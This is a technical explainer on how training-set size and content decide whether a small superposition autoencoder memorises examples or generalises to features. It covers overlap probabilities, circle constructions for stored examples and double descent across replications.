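# How the choice of training examples decides between memorisation and generalisation in superposition models

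## Superposition, memorisation and generalisation in a small autoencoder

A superposition model is a small neural network that represents more properties of its input than it has hidden units. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their co-authors built the best-known one in 2022 as a simplified stand-in for large networks, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The following year they trained it on limited numbers of examples, and it either memorised or generalised. With few examples it stored the examples themselves, whereas with many it represented properties that the examples share, which carry over to new inputs. The number of examples matters a great deal, but so does their content, which is partly luck because the examples are drawn at random.

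### Five directions in a plane

These properties are called features. "Is written in French" could be a feature of a text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of hidden activations, which has one dimension for every hidden unit. The hidden state is then the sum of the directions of the features present in the input, each multiplied by that feature's strength. One reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the hidden state with the feature's direction.

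If all the directions are at right angles, the reading is exact, but m dimensions have room for only m such directions. A network in superposition exceeds that limit by letting directions overlap. This causes interference, which means that reading one direction also picks up whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (September 2026), adopts a definition with two conditions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without the recovery condition the term would mean little, since any number of overlapping directions can fit in a plane.

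Five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle so that their tips form a regular pentagon, can represent five features. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for the two far features are cos 144° ≈ −0.81, though all four are absent. A decoder that turns negative numbers into zero removes the −0.81s without changing the true reading. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the other two false readings, but it also cuts the true one to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their readings before any subtraction are only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.62.

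So the scheme works only if such collisions are rare, which requires most features to be absent from most inputs (sparsity). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If red, green and blue are placed at 120° to one another in a plane, a dark red made of only one third red falls on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, and no decoder can tell them apart. Limiting every colour to at most two of the three primaries removes this ambiguity, but it also excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

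### The model and its loss

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses it to m hidden numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

h = Wx,  x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

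ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per feature. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Since m is smaller than n, the features cannot each have their own dimension.

The inputs are artificial. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an input has n(1 − S) active features on average. The loss is the squared distance between input and output, averaged over inputs:

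L = average of Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

Training adjusts W and b to lower it. (The 2022 paper also allows each feature's error to carry a weight, its importance.)

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which sharing a hidden unit helps, with two features and one hidden unit. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the model uses its hidden unit for one feature and outputs zero for the other, its expected loss is p. If it instead uses W = [1, −1], which puts the features at opposite ends of a line, it reproduces every input exactly unless both features are present. In that case they cancel and both outputs are zero, which gives an expected loss of 2p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2; at p = 0.05, it has a loss of 0.005 rather than 0.05. Sharing needs the ReLU, because a purely linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature, however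 rare the features are.

The bias involves a similar trade-off. If each arrow in the pentagon has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back as 1 and its neighbours as 0. But at half strength the feature comes back as 0.28, and below about 0.31 it comes back as 0. Elhage and colleagues found this sort of compromise in trained models, which had slightly negative biases and longer arrows to make up for them.

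### What the model learns from unlimited data

Elhage and colleagues worked in the limit of unlimited data, where there is no fixed set of examples to store. With five features of varying importance, two hidden units and dense inputs, their model gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With sparse inputs, it began to represent the other features too. When all five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

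A larger model, with n = 400 and m = 30, sorted its features into many small shapes in separate subspaces: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons. Nobody can inspect thirty dimensions by eye, so Elhage and colleagues defined a score for each feature, its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The score is the share of a dimension that feature i has to itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2cos²72° + 2cos²144° = 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5.

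The scores of all features can add up to at most m, and in trained models the total comes close to that limit. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden units, and the scores added up to roughly m across the whole range. They also proved that a model exactly at the limit must arrange its features in tight frames, which are groups of arrows that cover every direction of their subspace equally. Regular polygons and the other shapes reported in 2022 are tight frames.

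A low score is ambiguous, though. It can belong to a feature that the model has dropped or to one that shares its space with many others, and one has to look at the length of Wᵢ to know which. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, met this problem with 160 features, 20 hidden units and S = 0.99. Scores near 0.08 suggested that the model had dropped everything, yet the mean squared length was 1.40. (Bal's printed formula leaves out the rescaling to length 1. With it restored the scores come to about 0.11, not far from the 20/160 = 0.125 of an even split.)

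Later work supports the pentagon as a possible arrangement but shows that it is not always the best one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied models with two hidden units and exactly one active feature per input. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero and training can come to rest. With six features, the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and the pentagon 0.069, of which about 0.056 comes from ignoring the sixth feature. Shi and colleagues note that the original paper treats its detailed catalogue of shapes as tentative, and that the shapes change with the loss and the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), for instance, a ReLU autoencoder trained on twelve features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle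 when it had fewer than six hidden units and in opposite pairs when it had more.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model with n = 10,000 and found that narrow models leave some features with almost no arrow, even though all the features are statistically identical. Above a critical width, every feature gets one. That width grows as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a closely related result for features that are either present or absent: if the arrows are spread evenly enough, the ReLU decoder very probably identifies which features are present, as long as their number is at most of order m/log n. Guo and colleagues treat the polygons as the case with few hidden units and few active features. They do not consider finite training sets.

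### What changes with a fixed training set

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) kept the model but trained it on a fixed set of T examples, X₁ to X_T, instead of an endless supply of inputs. The inputs had n = 10,000 features and S = 0.999, so about ten features were active in each, and every input was rescaled to length 1. All features were equally important. By Guo and colleagues' formula, representing every feature would take roughly 70 hidden units, up to a constant factor, but many of the experiments used two.

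The model now minimises the training loss, which is its average error on those T examples. The test loss is its average error on fresh inputs from the same distribution. The two losses are equal with unlimited data, but they can differ greatly when T is small, because the model can lower the training loss in two ways.

The autoencoder can find good directions for a few features, as before, and the improvement carries over to new inputs because they contain the same features. It can instead treat each training example, with its whole pattern of active features, as a single unit and give that a direction. Suppose no two examples have an active feature in common, and let W = Σₖ uₖXₖᵀ, where the uₖ are points in the hidden space. Example k then lands exactly on uₖ. In decoding, Wᵀ turns uₖ into example k plus multiples of the other examples, which the ReLU and the bias can suppress as they suppress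 interference between features. Henighan and colleagues call a direction that serves one training example a "single data point feature" (an example feature, for short) and one that serves every input with a given property a "generalizing feature" (a shared feature).

Example features don't help the model reconstruct new inputs. A new input activates a different set of about ten features, so the model outputs fragments of training examples or nothing. Shared features help, but very little with two hidden units. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1 on inputs of length 1, and each of the 10,000 features accounts for about a ten-thousandth of that loss. Reconstructing five features perfectly would lower the test loss only to 0.9995. In the smallest models, "generalisation" therefore describes what the weights represent, not how well the model reconstructs new inputs.

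Henighan and colleagues found example features at small T and shared features at large T, with a bump in the test loss between them. This bump is a case of double descent, in which test loss rises and then falls again as the training set or the model grows. The rise seems odd, since more data should reduce overfitting.

To tell the two states apart they carried the dimensionality score over from features to examples. Write hₖ = WXₖ for the hidden vector of example k, and ĥₖ for the same vector at length 1. The example dimensionality is

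D(Xₖ) = ‖hₖ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥₖ · hⱼ)²

where the sum now runs over the training examples. Suppose a model with two hidden units has placed T examples at even spacing on a circle of radius r. The denominator is r² times the sum of cos²θ over the angles θ = 0, 360°/T, 2 × 360°/T and so on. Because cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, this sum equals T/2 plus half the sum of the cos 2θ terms, and for three or more evenly spaced points those terms cancel. What remains is

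D(Xₖ) = r² / (r²T/2) = 2/T

Five stored examples score 2/5 each, the same as five features in a pentagon. Two examples at opposite points are an exception and score 1/2 each, because they use only one of the two dimensions. A score of 2/T suggests that the examples are stored evenly, but one still has to check this against a plot of the hidden vectors. If two examples share one point and two more share another at right angles to it, all four score 2/4, even though the model cannot tell the members of each pair apart.

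Each of these training runs depends on two random seeds. The initialisation seed sets the starting weights. Training with two hidden units often gets stuck in a poor solution, so Elhage and colleagues fitted their two-dimensional models several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Henighan and colleagues did the same in some experiments. The data seed determines which T examples are drawn. Changing it changes the problem itself, because a different training set has a different loss with different minima. Henighan and colleagues expected some training sets to favour generalisation and others to "lend themselves to memorization". Their obvious case for memorisation was a set of orthogonal examples, which for non-negative inputs means examples with no active feature in common. They trained four models with different data seeds at each size and plotted the average test loss, which reduces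 the influence of any one unusual draw but also hides the differences between draws.

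## What a random training set contains, and which sets two hidden units can store exactly

From the recipe of Henighan and colleagues, we can calculate with elementary probability how often a random draw produces a set of orthogonal examples and how many times each feature appears. We can then use plane geometry to determine whether two hidden units can store the set exactly.

### How often examples overlap

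With n = 10,000 and S = 0.999, each feature is active in a given example with probability 0.001. An example has 10 active features on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and more than 97% of examples have between 4 and 17.

The probability that a particular feature is active in both of two examples is 0.001², or one in a million. With 10,000 features, the probability that the two examples share at least one is

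1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

T examples form T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If the pairs overlapped independently of one another, the whole set would be orthogonal with probability

P(all orthogonal) ≈ exp(−0.01 · T(T − 1)/2)

The approximation treats the pairs as independent, which is not quite true, but the error is small. In an orthogonal set each feature is active in at most one example, so the exact probability is (0.999^T + T · 0.001 · 0.999^(T−1))^10,000. At T = 30 this gives 0.014, and the approximation gives 0.013.

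| T | Probability that all examples are orthogonal | Expected number of overlapping pairs | Share of an example's active features that also occur in another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 2.9% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 49 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | about 5,000 | 63% |

This is the birthday problem. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples, and by T = 13 more than half of all draws contain an overlap. So at sizes like 5, 10 or 15, whether the set is orthogonal depends on the data seed. By T = 30 almost no set is orthogonal, although three quarters of the examples still don't overlap with any other.

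The overlaps are also slight. After rescaling to length 1, two examples that share one feature have an average inner product of about 0.07. This corresponds to an angle of about 86°, compared with 90° for examples that share no features.

If E features are active on average, two examples overlap with probability of about E²/n, as long as that number is small. With n = 1,000 and S = 0.99, an example still has ten active features on average, but the probability of overlap is nearly ten times as high, and ten examples are all orthogonal in only about 1% of draws. Henighan and colleagues chose high sparsity to make orthogonal examples more likely, and a large n to keep examples from having only one active feature. They also wanted enough active features to give all examples nearly the same length, but at such high sparsity this would have required inconveniently large vectors, so they rescaled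 the examples instead. Without the rescaling, the standard deviation of squared length would be about 42% of its mean.

### How often each feature appears

The number of examples in which a feature is active has very nearly a Poisson distribution with mean T(1 − S), which is T/1,000 here. In a set of 30 examples, about 296 of the 10,000 features are active at least once, and about 291 of those are active only once. If ten features are active once each, all in the same example, nothing in the data separates them, and a model that stores the example treats them as a single pattern.

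At T = 1,000, a feature appears once on average, but about 37% of features never appear, 37% appear once, 18% appear twice and 8% appear three or more times. The most frequent feature typically appears six or seven times. A model of any size trained on this set can learn nothing about the 37% of features that never appear.

At T = 10,000, each feature appears 10 times on average, which is roughly how often a feature must appear before trained models learn it. The standard deviation is 3.2. The most frequent feature appears about 24 times, and the five most frequent each appear at least about 22 times, more than twice the mean. These gaps shrink relative to the mean as the set grows. With a million examples, the most frequent feature would appear only about 12% more often than average.

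Counts somewhat understate how much features differ by chance, because the loss depends on squared strength and a feature's strength varies between appearances. At T = 10,000, the standard deviation is 32% of the mean for counts and about 42% for each feature's total squared strength over the training set.

With two hidden units and plenty of data, the model represents only about five features well, out of 10,000 that are equally likely to appear. These may be the features that happen to appear most often in the training set, and some evidence supports this. Guo and colleagues also trained models whose features differed in their true frequencies, and narrow models were more likely to represent the frequent ones. Leaving out a feature adds error roughly in proportion to its frequency, so leaving out rare features adds the least. In one of their experiments, the frequency of the i-th feature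 was proportional to i^(−0.2). Across 10,000 features, this gives a standard deviation of about 26% of the mean, which is less than the 32% that chance alone produces at T = 10,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same preference in a model with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden units, though its frequencies were far more uneven, with the most common feature a thousand times as frequent as the rarest.

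Chance differences between features in a random training set may have the same effect, but this is still a conjecture. Neither work studied a fixed training set, which also contains chance combinations of features and whose examples the model could store. The starting weights might matter more than these differences, since narrow models drop some features even when all features are statistically identical. To test the conjecture, one could fix a set of 10,000 examples, rank the features by their total squared strength, and train from many initialisation seeds. If the chance differences matter, the same highly ranked features should keep appearing in the pentagon, and different ones should appear when the training set is drawn with a new seed.

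### Orthogonal examples on a circle

Suppose the draw did produce T orthogonal examples of length 1. As before, W = Σₖ hₖXₖᵀ maps each example Xₖ to its own hidden vector hₖ, which we can choose freely.

Place the hidden vectors at even spacing on a circle of radius r. Each feature i that appears at all belongs to exactly one example, say example j, where its strength is Xᵢⱼ. Its direction is therefore Wᵢ = Xᵢⱼhⱼ. If the input is example k, output i before the ReLU is

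Xᵢⱼ(hⱼ · hₖ) + bᵢ

When k = j, this has to equal Xᵢⱼ. Since hⱼ · hⱼ = r², that fixes the bias:

bᵢ = −(r² − 1)Xᵢⱼ

When k is any other example, the feature is absent and the expression must be zero or less, which means hⱼ · hₖ ≤ r² − 1. The nearest neighbours on the circle come closest to breaking this condition. They lie at an angle of 2π/T, so their inner product is r² cos(2π/T), and the smallest radius that works is given by

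r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

Features that appear in no example get a zero direction and a zero bias, and the model outputs zero for them.

For T = 4 the formula gives r² = 1 and no bias. For T = 5 it gives r² ≈ 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 times the feature's strength, the same numbers as for a pentagon of features at full strength. For T = 30, where neighbours are 12° apart, r² is about 45.8. If one of those 30 examples contains a feature of strength 0.3, the reading for that feature is 0.3 × 45.8 ≈ 13.73 when that example is the input and 13.43 when a neighbour is the input. The bias of −13.43 brings these readings down to 0.3 and zero.

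Storing examples is easier than representing features in the same space. The pentagon loses weakly active features and makes errors when features are active together. Neither problem affects stored examples, because each training example always arrives at the same strength, which the bias can match exactly, and two training examples never arrive together. Henighan and colleagues had already observed that text a language model memorises word for word has this second property, since the presence of one memorised sequence rules out all the others.

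Research on matrix decomposition uses a similar construction. The numbers hⱼ · hₖ − (r² − 1) form a T × T matrix of rank at most 3, since the plane contributes two dimensions and the constant one more. The ReLU turns this matrix into the identity matrix, which has rank T. *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function* (Seraghiti, Awari and colleagues, 2023) credits Lawrence Saul with showing that the ReLU can turn a rank-3 matrix into an identity matrix of any size. *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition* (Gillis, Porcelli and Seraghiti, 2025) gives this as an example of how to compress sparse data by replacing the zeros with negative numbers chosen to lower the rank, which the ReLU then turns back into zeros.

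Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) reached a similar construction in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, which studies classifiers that can assign several labels to one input. They proved that 2k + 1 suitably chosen weights per label are enough to make every combination of up to k labels possible. For k = 1, their weights are a constant, a cosine and a sine, which is again a circle with a bias. Their result also suggests that the circle cannot pick out an arbitrary pair of stored examples at once, because their scheme would use five weights per label for this, corresponding to four hidden units and a bias.

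Training doesn't always find the circle. Henighan and colleagues occasionally saw two-dimensional models that, they believe, had put the points on two circles of different radii without merging the circles. They noted that such solutions require a large angular gap where the circles meet. For points of unequal length, the condition above becomes hⱼ · hₖ ≤ ‖hⱼ‖² − 1, which gives the minimum gap. If neighbouring points have squared lengths 20 and 45.8, the angle between them has to be at least 51°, compared with 12° on the single circle for 30 examples.

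### Why the weights grow so fast

Because the examples are orthogonal and of length 1, the sum of all squared weights in W equals the sum of the squared lengths of the hidden vectors, T · r². That is 7 for five examples, about 1,370 for thirty and about 50,700 for a hundred. For large T, 1 − cos(2π/T) is close to 2π²/T², so

r² ≈ T²/(2π²) and T · r² ≈ T³/(2π²)

Doubling the number of examples multiplies the total squared weight by about eight.

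A cleverer arrangement of the points could not avoid this growth. In this model, exact storage never brings two examples closer together than they were as inputs. To see why, note that for any two numbers u and v,

(ReLU(u) − ReLU(v))² ≤ (ReLU(u) − ReLU(v)) · (u − v)

Let u and v be the values of one output before the ReLU for examples j and k. If the model reproduces both examples exactly, summing the inequality over all outputs gives ‖Xⱼ − Xₖ‖² on the left. On the right the biases cancel, leaving (Xⱼ − Xₖ)ᵀWᵀ(hⱼ − hₖ) = ‖hⱼ − hₖ‖². Orthogonal examples of length 1 are √2 apart, so their hidden vectors must be at least √2 apart. Neighbours on the circle above are exactly √2 apart.

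The hidden vectors cannot fill the inside of the circle either. In *What You Will Gain By Rounding*, Neumann, Gemulla and Miettinen study how few dimensions are needed to reproduce a table of zeros and ones by applying a threshold. In two dimensions, each column needs a straight line that separates the points with a 1 from the points with a 0. The toy model's outputs obey the same rule, with one line per feature. Each orthogonal example has features that no other example has, so a line must separate its hidden vector from all the others. Every hidden vector is therefore a corner of a convex polygon.

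A polygon with T corners at least √2 apart has a perimeter of at least T√2, so it does not fit in a circle of radius less than T√2/(2π). The square of that radius is T²/(2π²), the same as before. Applying this argument to the k innermost points, for each k up to T, shows that when T is large, the total squared weight of any exact solution is at least about a third of the circle's.

The ReLU decoder uses a much larger range of hidden values than the counting bound from Shi and colleagues requires. If each of m hidden values lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish values δ apart, it can distinguish up to (1 + 2R/δ)^m states. With m = 2 and δ = √2, a grid of 1,000 points fits within R = 22, whereas the ReLU decoder's circle for 1,000 examples has a radius of 225.

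Weight decay makes large weights hard to maintain in training, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Henighan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 in most experiments. Going from 100 to 101 stored examples adds about 1,500 to the total squared weight, but lowers the training loss by at most about a hundredth of the loss from a blank output. A smaller circle needs smaller weights but reproduces each example more faintly. If r² stays at 45.8 for 100 examples and the biases are set so that neighbouring examples don't appear in the output, each example is reproduced at 9% of its strength. The example dimensionality would still be 2/T, because it does not depend on the radius.

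Trained models show signs of such a compromise. Henighan and colleagues found that the hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30 and then shortened quickly. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with their paper, found weights that kept growing between T = 100 and T = 1,000, so where growth stops seems to depend on details of the setup that neither he nor Henighan's group could identify. As in the circle construction, though, Jermyn's vector of biases was shorter than the overall size of W (the square root of the total squared weight) for small T and longer for somewhat larger T. In the construction, the ratio of the biases' length to the size of W is (r² − 1)/r, which first exceeds 1 at T = 7.

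Numerical precision also limits how many examples the model can store. Henighan and colleagues say that it can store any number of orthogonal examples of equal length "if given infinite floating-point precision". The output is a small difference between two large numbers, r²Xᵢⱼ and (r² − 1)Xᵢⱼ, and 32-bit arithmetic has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At T = 2,000, where r² is about 200,000, a single rounding can change the output by 1%. In practice, small models store a few hundred examples, and weight decay is likely to limit them well before rounding does.

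### When two examples share a feature

Take five examples on the pentagon, numbered in order around the circle, and let examples 1 and 3 share a feature with the same strength s in both. The feature's direction is now s(h₁ + h₃). (The overlap also shifts the hidden vectors of examples 1 and 3 slightly, in proportion to s², which can be ignored here.) When example 1 or 3 is the input, the reading is

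s · 1.45 · (1 + cos 144°) ≈ 0.28s

When the input is example 2, which lies between them and lacks the feature, the reading is

s · 1.45 · (2 cos 72°) ≈ 0.89s

The feature's bias would have to be +0.72s to restore it in examples 1 and 3, but −0.89s or lower to keep it out of example 2. No single bias does both, and the example without the feature gives a stronger reading than the two that have it.

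The problem is the positions of the examples that share the feature, not the sharing itself. If examples 1 and 2 share it instead, both give a reading of 1.89s and the other three give negative readings. A bias of −0.89s then reproduces the feature exactly in both examples and leaves it at zero in the others. This also works when the feature's strength differs between the two examples. A small change in the spacing of the points compensates for the shift in the hidden vectors.

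The line rule explains the difference. A line can separate two neighbouring corners of a polygon from all the others, but not two corners that aren't neighbours. So as long as every example has at least one feature of its own, any feature that appears in exactly two examples must belong to neighbours, whatever weights the model uses. Each example has only two neighbours, so it can't share such features with three different examples.

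This is rarely a problem at T = 30. Only about 1% of random training sets are orthogonal, but in nearly 90% of them no example overlaps with more than two others, and the examples can usually be placed around the circle in a suitable order. At T = 100, an average of about nine examples overlap with three or more others, and two hidden units can almost never store the set exactly. Orthogonality is therefore sufficient for exact storage but not necessary, and which examples overlap matters more than how many overlaps there are.

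There is no simple test for sets with many overlaps. Neumann and colleagues point out that deciding whether a given table of zeros and ones fits in two dimensions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Random tables with as many ones as zeros almost always need a number of dimensions proportional to their size. Counting gives a cruder limit. A model with two hidden units and 10,000 outputs can produce at most about 50 million combinations of active and inactive outputs, because 10,000 lines divide a plane into at most that many regions. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten active features from 10,000. Grivas and colleagues found that such limits can affect real classifiers. One trained on hospital records, with 8,921 labels and 50 dimensions, could not output a combination of seven labels that occurred in its test data.

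Approximate storage is much easier. The model can ignore every feature that occurs in more than one example and store only the rest. The remaining parts of the examples are orthogonal to one another, and since none is longer than 1, they fit on the same circle. Leaving aside the contribution of the weights, the training loss is the share of the examples' squared length that comes from the ignored features. On average this is 1 − 0.999^(T−1), which is 3% at T = 30, 9% at T = 100 and 50% at T = 700. The first overlaps prevent exact storage but leave most of each example intact, which helps explain why trained models still store examples from training sets much larger than those likely to be orthogonal.

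## Experiments that change the number of training examples

Henighan and colleagues trained the two-unit model on sets of many sizes, from a handful of examples to many thousands. Each run made 50,000 updates with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. Every update used the whole training set, because features this rare would have made updates from small random batches very noisy. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then fell gradually to zero. Chris Olah, one of the authors, had predicted that such a model would store examples, but producing the effect took careful tuning.

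### From a polygon of examples to a pentagon of features

With small training sets, the columns of W looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The example dimensionalities were close to the expected 2/T. This pattern lasted until about T = 700. Between about T = 700 and T = 5,000, the arrangements were messy and hard to interpret. From about T = 5,000, five features had high dimensionality scores and formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the other 9,995.

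The five features scored clearly below 2/5, the score for a perfect pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of ignored features, which still have tiny vectors. If each of these vectors were 1% as long as a pentagon feature's, its squared length would be a ten-thousandth as large, and on average half of that would count towards the denominator of the score. Together the 9,995 ignored features would add about 0.5 to the pentagon's 2.5, lowering the score from 0.40 to about 0.33.

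In these large training sets, the hidden vectors of the examples also formed a pentagon. At the features' true frequency, about one example in 200 contains one of the five, and only about one in 100,000 contains two or more. Five features therefore look much like five stored examples on a plot of hidden vectors, and telling them apart requires checking the columns of W as well.

The feature directions, like the hidden vectors, were longest at about T = 30, and both levelled off in the largest sets. The learning-rate schedule may explain why they stopped growing so early. AdamW moves a weight or bias by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, and the learning rates of all 50,000 updates add up to 25, so no weight or bias can move much more than 25 in total. To store 30 examples exactly on a circle, the model needs biases of about −22 for the strongest features (those with a strength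 of about 0.5 after rescaling). For 40 examples it needs about −40, which is beyond that limit. By this rough estimate, the schedule limits exact storage sooner than weight decay does, since the weight decay of 0.01 would shrink an otherwise unchanging weight by only 22% over the run.

Between the two orderly arrangements, the average test loss peaked at about 1.01, barely above the loss of 1 that a model gets by always outputting zero. A model would reach 1.01 if, for example, it output a complete but unrelated training example for one new input in a hundred and zeros for the rest.

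Storing a few examples does not raise the loss on new inputs above 1, because those inputs land far too close to the centre of the circle. With 30 examples on the circle, the biases block all output unless a hidden vector reaches 98% of the circle's radius, and a new input that shares one feature with one stored example typically reaches about 7%.

### How much overlap the stored examples tolerate

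At T = 700, where the polygon pattern ended, each example shares a feature with about seven others on average, and more than 99% of examples share a feature with at least one other. Trained models can therefore arrange their training examples evenly even when the examples aren't all orthogonal.

It is less certain whether the models can still reproduce 700 examples. With so many points, the example dimensionality depends on their spacing almost as little as it depends on the circle's radius. If 700 points lay on a circle at random angles, their scores would typically differ from 2/700 by only about 3%. Scores close to 2/T therefore mainly show that the hidden vectors have nearly equal lengths. Training must have made the lengths nearly equal, because random starting weights give the examples hidden vectors of very unequal lengths. But equal lengths don't guarantee good reconstruction. The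 training loss measures more directly how much of each example a model has stored.

### Wider models, weight decay and longer training

Models with two hidden units are easy to plot but hard to train, so failed optimisation could have caused the bump. To check this, Henighan and colleagues trained four models for each combination of T and m and averaged their test losses. Training gave much more consistent results above m = 3, and the bump was still there. In some parts of the grid, a larger training set or a larger model raised the test loss.

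In models with four hidden units, lower weight decay made the bump larger, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it. At that setting, AdamW cannot push any weight much beyond 1, because the decay cancels even its largest steps.

Longer training also made the bump larger. Jermyn's replication suggests how this could happen, because some of his models trained on 10,000 examples represented shared features for a while but lost them by the end of training.

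### Two replications

Jermyn repeated the two-unit experiment and found the same sequence: a polygon of examples, a disordered middle range, and a pentagon of features, but the training-set sizes were quite different.

| Change in the model | Experiment | T | Other examples with which an average example overlaps | Average appearances of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon pattern ends | Henighan and colleagues | 700 | 7 | 0.7 |
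| Polygon pattern ends | Jermyn | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pentagon of features begins | Henighan and colleagues | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Pentagon of features begins | Jermyn | 20,000 | 200 | 20 |

Jermyn's test losses in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. A loss of 5,000 means the error is about 70 times as long as the input. His largest biases were also roughly three times the size of the original ones. The differences persisted when he reran the models and remain unexplained, since as far as he could tell he had trained the models exactly as the paper described.

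Larger weights and biases can explain larger errors. With 30 examples on the exact circle, a hidden vector that lands half a radius outside it can produce a feature at 24 times its stored strength. It is harder to explain why the polygon pattern ended at fewer examples in Jermyn's models. If storage ends when the weights can grow no further, models with larger weights should store more examples. Because the pattern ended at different numbers of examples, 700 is not a fixed limit of the two-unit model. In both experiments, the training set did not need to be orthogonal.

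Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each ten times as likely to be active (S = 0.99). The bump came at training sets a tenth as large. This would be consistent with its position depending on either how often each feature appears or the number of features, because Hobbhahn changed both by a factor of ten.

Hobbhahn also found double descent in models with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Hidden values in such a model cannot be negative, so the biases shifted the ring of examples into the quadrant where both values are positive. Double descent also appeared with cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to choose among classes. In one version, where the task was to name the input's strongest feature, a model trained on 500 examples classified all of them correctly but had 0% accuracy on new inputs. Hobbhahn tentatively concluded that double descent should occur in many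 settings, although all of these experiments used sparse artificial data.

### Why the test loss can peak without label noise

Many demonstrations of double descent rely on label noise, meaning that some training examples have wrong answers. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), for example, networks trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s improved steadily as they grew wider, and double descent appeared only when 20% of the training labels were noisy. The toy model has no wrong answers, because the correct output is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues suggested that compression acts like label noise, since two hidden units cannot preserve 10,000 features.

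*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) supports this suggestion with an analysis of linear regression. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and a model fits y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Its first training example is (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) with y = 1. Many pairs (β₁, β₂) fit this example, and the smallest, (1, 0), happens to be correct. Gradient descent starting from zero finds this smallest solution.

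The second example is (1, 0.1) with y = 1.1, which departs from the rule by 0.1. Now the only exact fit is β = (1, 1), which predicts 1 instead of 0 for the new input (0, 1). The two examples differ by only 0.1 in x₂, so estimating the effect of x₂ from them multiplies the error by ten. A third example, (1, 1) with y = 1, makes an exact fit impossible, and the least-squares fit predicts −0.04 for the new input. As the training set grew, the error went from 0 to 1 to 0.04, and it was largest when the number of examples equalled the number of adjustable parameters.

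In general, the part of the error that causes the peak is

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x · vᵣ)(uᵣ · E)

Here x is the new input, and the vᵣ are perpendicular directions in input space. The singular value σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along vᵣ. E lists the residuals, the errors that even the best possible model of this kind makes on the training examples, and uᵣ is the pattern of residuals that would produce a false effect of vᵣ in the fitted model. A term is large when the training inputs hardly vary along vᵣ, the residuals line up with uᵣ, and the new input extends far along vᵣ.

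The smallest singular value tends to be lowest when there are as many examples as parameters. Each new example mostly repeats directions earlier examples covered, so the last missing direction usually gets very little variation until further examples add more. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data and on three public datasets about life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. The peak disappeared when they removed the small singular values, when they confined the test inputs to directions the training inputs covered well, and when they replaced the targets with the best linear model's predictions.

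The residuals need not be random. *Double Descent Demystified*, a later version published in ICLR Blogposts, lists noise, a model of the wrong form and missing input variables as possible sources. The toy model has residuals because it leaves out nearly all of its features.

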